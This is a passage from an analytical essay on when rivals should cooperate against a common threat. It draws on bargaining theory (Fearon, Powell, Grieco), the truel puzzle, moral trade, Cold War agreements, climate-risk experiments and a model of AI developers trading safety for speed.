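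The subjects behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When the division of the money was binding from the start, extra votes made no significant difference to the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition, as long as that player lacked a majority. When the division came later, a player who was too strong got into the winning coalition significantly less often and earned less on average. Letting the players discuss beforehand how they meant to share the money did not solve the problem. However, the subjects risked only money, and no outside danger pressed them to accept a bad partner.

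Real dictators also have good reason to fear the people around them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, since the officers who stage a coup may never have been the ruler's partners against anybody. Egorov and Sonin also report Newson and Trebbi's objection that it is misleading to describe these struggles as winner-take-all. In many autocracies, several factions share power for a long time because none can defeat the others. But the model allows for that too, since Three, Four and Five are in this position.

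### Standing aside while rivals fight

A weak actor can also refuse to join either side and let its rivals wear each other down. The usual illustration is a three-way duel, or truel. In the Futility Closet (2010) version, the poor shot hits one time in three, the good shot two times in three, and the perfect shot every time. They take turns firing in that order until one is left. The puzzle is whom the poor shot should aim at first.

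The poor shot should fire into the air. If he kills the good shot, the perfect shot kills him on the next turn. If he kills the perfect shot, the good shot fires next and wins their duel with probability 6/7. If he fires into the air, the good shot will aim at the perfect shot, who is a greater danger to him than the poor shot is. One of those two will soon be dead, and the poor shot will get the first shot at the survivor.

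The poor shot can survive in two ways after missing on purpose. With probability 2/3, the good shot kills the perfect shot, and the poor shot then wins the remaining duel with probability 3/7 because he fires first. With probability 1/3, the good shot misses and is killed, and the poor shot gets one try at the perfect shot, which succeeds with probability 1/3. His total chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 per cent. The programming example in SWI-Prolog's *Truel, or duel among three opponents* gives the same figure. It gives him a chance of 59/189 (31 per cent) if he aims at the perfect shot and 50/189 (26 per cent) if he aims at the good one.

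The same method gives the good shot a 38 per cent chance of surviving and the perfect shot only 22 per cent, so the worst marksman is the most likely to live. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral (2006) review the paradox that the best shot need not have the best chance of survival.

Staying out works well here because the two better shots have good reason to shoot at each other first, and the winner of their fight is no stronger than before. This changes if whoever kills the perfect shot inherits his aim, as a conqueror might take over a defeated country's factories. The poor shot then survives with probability 1/3 whether he fires into the air or at the perfect shot, so he gains nothing by waiting.

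Some Americans saw the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 as a chance to let two enemies fight. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, said the United States should help Russia if Germany was winning and Germany if Russia was winning. Ten years later, TIME recalled him saying that this would "let them kill as many as possible". He added that he didn't want to see Hitler victorious "under any circumstances", though he thought neither government cared about keeping its word.

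Truman proposed helping whichever side was losing, rather than staying out. This would keep both sides in the war, much as Three might support whichever of Four and Five was in danger of being removed. His proviso ruled out a German victory, but he said nothing similar about a Soviet one, so the plan was less even-handed than it sounds.

This strategy would have been hard to carry out. The United States would have had to judge which side was losing early enough to act, when many Western officials expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months. Either side might also have made peace if it learned that its helper wanted it to suffer heavy losses. The war on that front went on to kill around 27 million Soviet citizens, and considering only who comes out strongest ignores those deaths.

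A contemporary report in TIME made a more modest claim about how America benefited. Hitler now had to fight for Russian resources that people had expected him to get without fighting, and the United States had gained at least some days or weeks to arm. But the magazine warned that this time was useless unless the country used it urgently. A German victory would have given Hitler the resources anyway.

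### When a partner gains more

The same worry can arise when nobody is about to remove anybody. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states may turn down an agreement that benefits them if it benefits their partner more, because the partner could later use the advantage against them. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

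where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the gap. If a state gains 10 and its partner gains 14, the agreement is worth 6 to the state when *k* is 1, and −2 when *k* is 3. Grieco expected *k* to be higher for an old adversary than for an old friend.

Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that we need not assume states care about the gap between their gains for its own sake. In his model, states care only about what they end up with themselves, and a partner's larger gain matters if the partner can use it to attack profitably. Cooperation breaks down when fighting uses up so little that an attack would be profitable, but the same states can accept unequal gains when fighting would use up too much. The strong kingdom that can seize the rest of a province for 2 is in the first situation, and the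 one that would have to spend 6 is in the second.

Powell's version is more useful to a government choosing an ally, because the government can ask what the ally could do with its gains. An ally that gains tanks, for example, is more worrying than one that gains medicines worth the same amount.

Duncan Snidal replied differently in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He argued that concern about relative gains prevents much less cooperation when there are more than two states, because a state that refuses to work with one rival may fall behind the others. When two partners again gain 10 and 14 but an enemy gains nothing, the state that gains 10 falls 4 behind its partner and moves 10 ahead of the enemy. If it weighs both comparisons equally, it comes out 3 ahead on average and should cooperate.

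But the third state in this example is the enemy the partners mean to defeat. Once they defeat it, only the gap of 4 between the partners is left. Snidal's reply is therefore most reassuring when other powers will remain to balance a victorious ally.

### Enemies who would leave nobody alive

The warlord model treats the enemy as an ordinary player. Five wants a share of the prize, can live alongside the others and restrains Four by being there. The model also gives every removed actor a payoff of zero, no matter who wins. Three therefore has no reason to prefer Four's victory to Five's, so the model cannot represent a common threat.

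Suppose Three values life under Four's rule at *u*, as in the earlier comparison, instead of at nothing. As long as the standoff with Five can last, it gives him 0.25, so he should still refuse to help Four if *u* is below 0.25 and help if it is above. If the standoff is about to end in a victory for Five that is worth nothing to him, and his help could prevent it, he should help at any value of *u* above zero.

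The assumption that a defeated enemy is gone for good is also too strong for most wars between states. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, ten years after Germany's unconditional surrender, and helped its former enemies balance against the Soviet Union, their former ally. A weak state can take more risks with a strong partner if it might later get help from the old enemy. The assumption fits much better when the winner kills the losers, or when nobody survives.

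If a plague that may kill both Three and Four replaces Five, it does not protect Three from Four afterwards. If both survive, Four can remove Three whether or not Three helped fight the disease. Like the king who faced a plague with his rival, Three should join the fight if that improves their odds of survival and Four's rule is better than death, even though he is certain to lose afterwards.

The aftermath can still matter if the fight changes the balance. Three might exhaust his army while Four saves his own, or Four might learn to use the disease as a weapon. Three then has reason to bargain over who does the dangerous work and who controls the cure, and he may refuse to help if the terms are bad enough. But his main reason for refusing to help against Five, that defeating the enemy would remove his protection, no longer applies.

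He might also prefer to contain the plague without ending it, so that Four still needs him. This would be dangerous, because if containment has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that both warlords are alive after ten years is only about 60 per cent.

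## The case for agreeing terms before joining forces

A weak partner has the most bargaining power while the strong one still needs its help. Once they have beaten the common enemy, the weak partner has to take what the strong one leaves it. Some people therefore argue that rivals should unite, but only after agreeing on what each will get, and on terms that both will still have reason to keep after the victory.

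### Why some agreement is usually possible

Both sides lose something in a war, so whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon built his theory of war on this observation. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two players who can split $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

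More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that side A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting. A does better than it would in a war if its share is above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B does better if A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between these two figures. It widens as the costs of fighting rise, and it shifts in favour of the stronger side. If one of the two players had a 0.8 chance of winning, that player's range would run from $60 to $100.

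Fearon's players have no common enemy, but one is easy to add. Suppose a robber has an even chance of taking the whole $100 unless the players join forces, which is sure to drive him off. Without an alliance, each player can expect half of $30, or $15. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $15 to staying apart, so the range of shares acceptable to both widens to between $15 and $85.

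Suppose that driving off the robber leaves one player with a 0.8 chance of beating the other. She can then expect $60 from a fight, and he can expect nothing. If he waits until the robber has gone to bargain, he cannot insist on any share.

One of Fearon's two main reasons why rational rivals fail to agree is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If two players competing for $100 are both certain they would win, each values a fight at $80 after costs, and no split will satisfy them both. Talking may not help, because each gains by overstating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by explaining how it planned to win, because doing so would have spoiled the plan. A potential ally has a similar reason to exaggerate how well it could manage alone.

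The other reason is the commitment problem, which even explains quarrels over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that rivals could settle any indivisible dispute by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war and keeping what the war would have destroyed. But neither rival can be sure the other will accept the result, because the loser can still start the war.

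### How a shift in power breaks a deal

The two players facing the robber might agree beforehand to split the money equally. After they win, the stronger one can expect $60 from a fight, so she has no reason to settle for $50. Her partner can hope to keep $40 at best, and may keep much less because she knows he would gain nothing by fighting. He should still join if he expects to keep more than $15.

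But suppose the victory would give her a 0.95 chance of beating him at a cost of only $5. She could then expect $90 from a fight, so the most he could hope to keep is $10. He should therefore take his chances with the robber, although both would prefer an equal split that she could be held to.

Powell shows that the same thing happens when rivals divide a yearly income. Suppose two evenly matched kingdoms dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield, so each can expect 40 a year by fighting now. One kingdom's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8. From next year it could get 64 a year by fighting, and nobody will believe a promise to take less, so its rival can expect at most 36. The rising kingdom can offer the whole 100 this year to compensate. But if both kingdoms value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, 100 now and 36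 a year afterwards are worth 784 in total to the rival. Fighting now is worth 800, so the rival attacks while it can. Fearon says that the declining side in such wars fears the peace it will have to accept more than a future attack.

A smaller shift does no such harm. If the rising kingdom's chance were going up only to 0.7, the rival could keep 44 a year, which is more than it would get by fighting. When both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for a breakdown is

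Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. With a fifth destroyed, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to break the deal.

The speed of the shift also matters. If the chance climbs to 0.8 over three years, at 10 points a year, the rising kingdom can give its rival the whole yield for three years before the rival has to live on 36 a year. This is worth about 903 to the rival, which now prefers peace because the early payments compensate it for ending up weak.

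Fearon and Powell were explaining wars between rivals, whereas a reluctant ally will usually stay at home rather than attack. Their reasoning still applies to allies, because victory itself often causes the large, sudden shift in power they describe. A weak partner should therefore ask for as much as possible in advance, such as a fortress or a province it can hold, and assume that promises about the distant future will bring only what the victor would concede anyway.

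### Trading when the disagreement is about values

Kingdoms can divide revenue, but rivals may instead disagree about what kind of future is worth having. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that such rivals can often still strike a bargain. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists would give up most wild habitats to prevent the suffering in them. The two sides are racing to control an artificial general intelligence, and whoever does so first will decide the matter for good. Each side has an even chance, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each can expect 50.

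Tomasik suggests that the welfarists could agree to remove only 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need, and to keep some members of every species. Because each side gives up what it values least, each might value this compromise at 60 per cent of a total victory. Both would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

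Each side's share depends on its power. In another version, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the ecologists can expect 80 from a fight and the welfarists 20. Tomasik applies the Nash solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory that picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. It gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. He accepts that this is a form of "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it. A group with no chance of winning has nothing to offer in a bargain. A small group that expects to grow should be slow to settle, since it may get better terms later, and its rivals should insist on terms now for the same reason.

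Some actors would still rather fight. If someone values resources by the square of their quantity, half of everything is worth only a quarter of the whole to him, so he prefers an even chance of getting it all. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare. He considers sacred values a more familiar obstacle, because offering people money for something sacred tends to harden them against a deal, though they may accept a concession on something the other side holds equally sacred. He also admits that all these bargains need a way to enforce them, which will be hardest to find if one faction controls everything and has no opposition left.

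In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives an example that needs no futuristic technology. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If both give the money to Oxfam instead, the balance between the two sides on gun control stays roughly the same, and a cause they both like gets $2,000.

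The trade can work even if Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then sees the two original gifts, taken together, as equivalent to $500 for her cause. She should agree to the trade if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher.

Rivals facing a common threat can make the same exchange with soldiers. Two kings can each move a regiment from their shared border to fight an invader, even if neither likes the other's plans for the future. The balance on the border stays the same, and the invader faces two more regiments.

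Ord says that the main practical obstacle to moral trade is lack of trust, which he divides into two problems. Rebecca needs to know both that Christopher has given the money to Oxfam and that he would otherwise have given it to the gun-control charity, but a receipt can prove only the first. Similarly, a king may offer to withdraw a regiment he was about to disband anyway. Bargaining can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a king might send extra regiments to the border so that he has more to withdraw. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that backfired. But rivals under threat may not have time to learn from their mistakes.

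Some evidence suggests that people would accept such exchanges. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities seemed open to trades like Rebecca and Christopher's between Democrats and Republicans, and somewhat smaller majorities to trades between opponents and supporters of abortion rights. People with stronger views were less willing. Respondents' main practical worry was whether they could believe the other side, followed by discomfort at putting a price on their principles. These are early results from a draft, and agreeing to a trade in a survey is much easier than keeping to one. A website called Repledge tried to match opposing political donations in 2012, but it went offline before anyone made a trade, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

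### Making terms hold without goodwill

Rivals who don't trust each other can still make an agreement that neither gains by breaking. The most familiar way is inspection. Ord observes that if each party can check on the other from time to time and call off the deal, a single prisoner's dilemma becomes a repeated one with no fixed end, which gives both a reason to keep cooperating.

Inspection helps only if it reveals cheating before the damage is beyond repair. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a breach, because he would be dead. Annual inspections are enough for a promise about charitable donations, but not for a promise about a weapon that takes a month to build.

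The parties can also put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. If a party would gain 10 by breaking the deal and has a one in four chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 40 should deter it. Ord recommends escrow, in which a third party holds the money. Governments have a harder time finding a third party, and medieval kings often used hostages instead.

Dividing the exchange into small steps makes the necessary deposit much smaller. Suppose two rivals each have supplies worth 6 to themselves and 10 to the other, so each gains 4 from an exchange. If they exchange everything at once, a cheat saves 6 by sending nothing. If they use ten equal instalments, a cheat saves only 0.6 and loses the gain of 0.4 on each instalment still to come. He has a reason to continue until the exchange is nearly over, and a deposit of a little over 0.6 is enough to deter him from cheating after that.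 Either party can also stop after a bad instalment without having lost much. Victoria and Paul, another pair in Ord's paper, have a similar arrangement. She gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty while he eats no meat, and either can end the deal at any time.

But rivals can't make some concessions in stages. A country that shares a secret, for example, can't take it back if the other side cheats. In such cases rivals can cooperate on a narrower subject, where a partner that cheated would gain little it could use against them. This requires much less inspection but leaves most of their quarrel unaddressed.

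### Allying with a rival to keep it in check

In a 1976 essay on European alliances between 1815 and 1945, the historian Paul Schroeder argued that many served to restrain or manage an ally as well as to add strength against an enemy, the purpose governments often gave. Bismarck, for instance, used Germany's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary partly to stop Vienna from provoking Russia.

In *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), Patricia Weitsman developed the idea of tethering, in which a state that feels moderately threatened by a rival may ally with it to keep the hostility under control. Allies consult each other and can see a little more of each other's plans. In 1881, for example, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia each promised to stay neutral if another of them went to war with a fourth power, and to consult about the Balkans, where Austrian and Russian interests clashed. The agreement lapsed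 in 1887 after Austria-Hungary and Russia quarrelled over Bulgaria. Weitsman found that such alliances tend to be loose, as one would expect when the members distrust each other.

These cases suggest that a rival that fears the aftermath may be safer inside the alliance, where it has some influence and some warning, than outside it. But an ally restrains its partner only as long as it wants to. In July 1914, for example, Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia.

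### What Washington and Moscow managed to agree on

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, so their agreements are a good test of whether terms can substitute for trust.

The campaign against smallpox is the most successful example. At the World Health Organization's 1958 assembly, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating the disease worldwide, when it was killing around two million people a year, and offered 25 million doses of vaccine annually. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a think-tank case study, the United States at first treated the plan as a Soviet scheme that competed with its own campaign against malaria. It changed its mind in 1965 and provided money, technical staff and an American director, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979. The last naturally occurring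 case was in 1977. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela calls the campaign arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers during the Cold War.

Both governments had selfish reasons to take part. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year on protection against a disease it no longer had. It eventually put $32 million into eradication, about what it spent on protection in two years. It also wanted to improve its image, which the Vietnam War had damaged. Neither side could gain much by cheating, since a country that held back vaccine would only have prolonged its own costs.

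The work was also fairly easy to check. Smallpox leaves a rash that health workers can recognize anywhere, and laboratories can test a vaccine. Five countries, including both superpowers, drew up a common manual for producing and testing it. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Henderson raised the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts and they resolved it. The campaign had begun without trust, and Moscow had objected to having an American in charge, but CSIS reports that Soviet officials later told Henderson they had looked into him and trusted him.

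The agreement did not cover military laboratories. According to the history website Not Even Past, a senior official from the Soviet biological weapons programme revealed in 1992 that the programme had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox and secretly stored a large amount of the virus. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease had gone. So even this narrow, humane project gave one partner a possible advantage, and nobody was inspecting for it. The United States and Russia have also repeatedly put off destroying their remaining stocks of the virus, saying that researchers still need them.

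The hotline required even less. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The next June, the two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Each sent the other machines that used the sender's alphabet. Each also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods. Operators could check that the line worked by sending test messages around the clock, but neither side could check whether the other's leader was telling the truth.

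The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, Washington used it to tell Moscow why aircraft from the American fleet in the Mediterranean had taken off. But the agreement that set up the hotline settled none of the disputes that might have led to a war.

The United States and the Soviet Union both made concessions to reach the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The United States dropped its plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union accepted that American weapons could stay in West Germany under American control. Both promised not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone else. Countries without such weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for a right to civilian nuclear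 technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material that non-nuclear members declare. The treaty does not require them to inspect the superpowers' arsenals, and it sets no date for disarmament, which many non-nuclear members have complained about ever since. The checks also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running alongside its declared sites. Inspectors found it after the Gulf War of 1991. Any member can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

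Even so, according to an assessment quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), scores of formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as staying non-nuclear came to seem the right thing for a respectable country to do. That norm partly made up for the limits of inspection. However, the superpowers had mostly agreed to restrict other countries, which is much easier than agreeing to restrict each other.

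None of these agreements settled who would win the Cold War. They are good evidence that rivals with limited trust in each other can cooperate on a limited subject, but they do not show that rivals can agree in advance on how to divide power after a shared victory.

### The price of bargaining first

People who favour uniting first will object that the enemy can act before the talks end. Britain and France were still negotiating with Stalin in August 1939 when he signed a pact with Hitler. Extra terms can also drive away possible members, and a partner who knows the others are desperate can hold out for more.

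The two-stage comparison used earlier can show how much delay is acceptable. With *u* at 0.2, allying at once gave a 0.8 chance of survival and a 0.4 chance of prevailing afterwards, for a total of 0.416. Suppose that by negotiating first, an actor could keep its chance of prevailing at 0.5. The total would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the talks took no time. The actor should therefore negotiate first only if the delay leaves its chance of survival above about 0.69. That allows about seven months of talks if each month removes 2 per cent of the remaining chance of survival, but little more than one month if each removes 10 per cent.

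A deal could also make defeat easier to bear. If the rivals agreed on protections for the loser that raised *u* from 0.2 to 0.5, the alliance would be worth negotiating for even if the chance of survival fell to about 0.6 and the odds of winning did not improve. Actors with little time may do better to bargain over how the winner will treat the loser than over who will win. But the winner must have a reason to respect the protections, so a joint declaration of good intentions will not be enough.

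Small matters may not be worth negotiating. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agreeing and verifying terms can take more effort than a minor exchange justifies, and that it is often hard to tell whether a government has made a real concession or would have done the same thing anyway. Its essay recommends helping rival groups without a contract when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to them is large, and stopping if they don't reciprocate.

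In an emergency, rivals can also agree the urgent terms first and negotiate the rest while they fight the common enemy. Britain and the Soviet Union did this in July 1941, when they signed an agreement that left post-war borders open. In December Stalin asked Britain to recognize his frontiers of June 1941, which included the Baltic states, and the two governments argued about it for months without interrupting the war. Their treaty of May 1942 left the frontiers out. By 1944 the Red Army was advancing across that territory, and Britain had much less to bargain with.

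## Whether the danger is really shared

The case for uniting assumes a common threat, and rivals often can't agree that they face one. A king may refuse to help fight a plague because he doubts that it will reach him, because he would rather risk it than see his neighbour come out ahead, or because he expects his neighbours to stop it without him. Better evidence might persuade a king who doubts the danger, but it won't persuade the other two. The three are also hard to tell apart, because a king who wants others to do the work can always claim to be unconvinced.

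### Doubt about the danger

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested how the size of a risk affects cooperation against it. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 by the end. If it reached the target, the students kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

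A fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what a student would keep if everyone paid that much with what a student could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Left if everyone pays €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

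The groups facing a 10 per cent risk did nothing foolish, at least if they cared only about money, because insuring against the loss would have cost them more than they stood to lose on average. The groups facing a 90 per cent risk are more worrying. Half of them failed, though only narrowly, even though they were in an assurance game, had no enemies within the group and knew the odds.

Rivals usually disagree about the odds as well. Suppose some of the six students believe the risk is 90 per cent and the rest believe it is 10 per cent and pay nothing. Four believers can raise the €120 by paying €30 each, which leaves each with €10, more than the €4 they could expect to keep otherwise. Three believers would have to give up all their money, so they won't pay. The group can therefore raise the money with two doubters but not with three. This also gives people a reason to pretend to doubt. A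 student who persuades the others that he will never pay might keep €40 instead of €20, as long as not too many others try the same.

Later experiments suggest that talking helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes one in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds and three others pay nothing. When the players could choose for themselves, those who had paid nothing, and so had more money left, went on paying much less. Groups were far more likely to succeed if they could exchange nonbinding pledges, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but it had no effect on committed free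 riders. It mainly helped willing contributors keep going when the group fell behind.

### Doubt about how much is enough

Allies may agree that an invader is dangerous without knowing whether it will take 150,000 soldiers to stop him or 200,000. In a laboratory study of this problem, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that players cooperated no less when they didn't know how bad a catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much effort would prevent it.

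The reason is clearest in their follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Students played once, in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

If everyone knows the group needs exactly 150 chips, the players are in an assurance game. If each player buys 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, each spends €6. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody wants to shirk as long as the others pay. But if nobody else is buying, one player's 20 chips can't save the group, and he does better to buy none.

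Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, another chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Every chip also earns him €0.05, so he gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get back €2. The uncertainty has therefore turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but no player gains by buying an expensive chip himself.

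The change comes when the range of possible thresholds is about 15.8 chips wide, because at that width an expensive chip returns exactly what it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower and wider ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Chips needed | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Result | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
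| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 1 group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

The students came from the same university and the researchers assigned them at random, so the players in the bottom row were probably no less honest than those in the top row. They broke their pledges more often because keeping them was no longer in their interest. A government that sees a rival fall short of its promises may likewise be seeing the effect of an uncertain threat rather than bad faith.

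Real rivals can watch each other for years and learn more about the danger as they go. Hurlstone and colleagues tried to model this with a ten-round game played in groups of six. Groups that knew they had to raise $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the chance was 42 per cent. Some groups got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 per cent. The groups clearly paid more after this warning, but there were too few of them to rule out luck as the reason for the better result. Only two of these ten groups raised the $132 that would have made them safe, although each player would have had to pay just $2 more than the $20 needed to reach the middle of the range.

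A warning about where a threshold lies may also come too late for people to stop before reaching it. Hurlstone and colleagues, like Barrett and Dannenberg, recommend enforcement instead, citing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, which gives a country a reason to join even if it doubts the danger.

### When beating the rival matters more

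The players in these experiments did not gain from each other's losses, but rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between AI developers shows how this can make a danger worse even when everyone believes the danger is real.

Each of *n* teams has a capability set at random between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *µ* is small.

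Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. As before, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team with enmity *e*. Since either team's AI would succeed with probability *s*, winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

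*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The table gives the results for two teams when *µ* is 0.5.

| Enmity | Value of the rival's success | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff | Payoff if both were completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
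| 0.75 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.625 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

At an enmity of 0.5 or 0.75, the teams face a common threat and agree on which outcome would be worst. They still run at least a 50 per cent risk of it, because cutting corners improves a team's own chance of winning, while the danger falls on both. At an enmity of 0.5, each team would do twice as well if both took every precaution.

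More competitors increase the risk. Two teams with an enmity of 0.25 face no risk, but five such teams face a 60 per cent risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the number of competitors and may also reduce enmity.

Information can also be harmful. If the two teams in the table can see each other's capabilities, the risk at an enmity of 0.25 rises from zero to 42 per cent, because a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay ahead. An inspector who checks a rival's precautions provides different information from one who reports how fast the rival is advancing, so this result does not necessarily count against the inspections that help rivals keep a bargain. The model does not cover such checks, because no team in it can observe another's precautions and make its own depend on them.

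The exact percentages depend on assumptions that real rivals won't meet. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that enmity is never above 1. No team can decide not to build the AI, and all the teams agree on how dangerous carelessness is, which real developers do not. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that a team may need some kinds of safety to make its system work at all, so caution would not always slow it down. The same reader proposed adding a government regulator. These changes could make the race much safer, but as long as precautions slow teams down somewhat and nobody enforces them, a team that minds losing more will have more reason to skip them.

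### The German Communists and their main enemy

Rivals can also rank a danger wrongly. In 1928 the Communist International, through which Moscow directed Communist parties abroad, announced that capitalism was approaching its final crisis and that social democrats were helping to prop it up. The German Communist Party (KPD) began calling the Social Democrats (SPD) "social fascists" and treated them as the main enemy. The Nazis had won only 2.6 per cent of the vote that May, so this seemed less reckless then than it does now.

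The Communists also had real grievances. In 1919 an SPD-led government used right-wing volunteer troops to crush a Communist rising, and some of those troops murdered the party's leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. In May 1929 the Berlin police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about thirty people after Communists defied a ban on demonstrations. Macumber (2019) argues that the charge of social fascism ultimately grew out of what the SPD did in parliament and elections, though both parties added to the hostility. In *Fighting Fascism*, John K (2019) also says that the SPD's treachery made the Communists wary of it. The left-wing magazine that published his essay added a note that the KPD had nevertheless made major mistakes.

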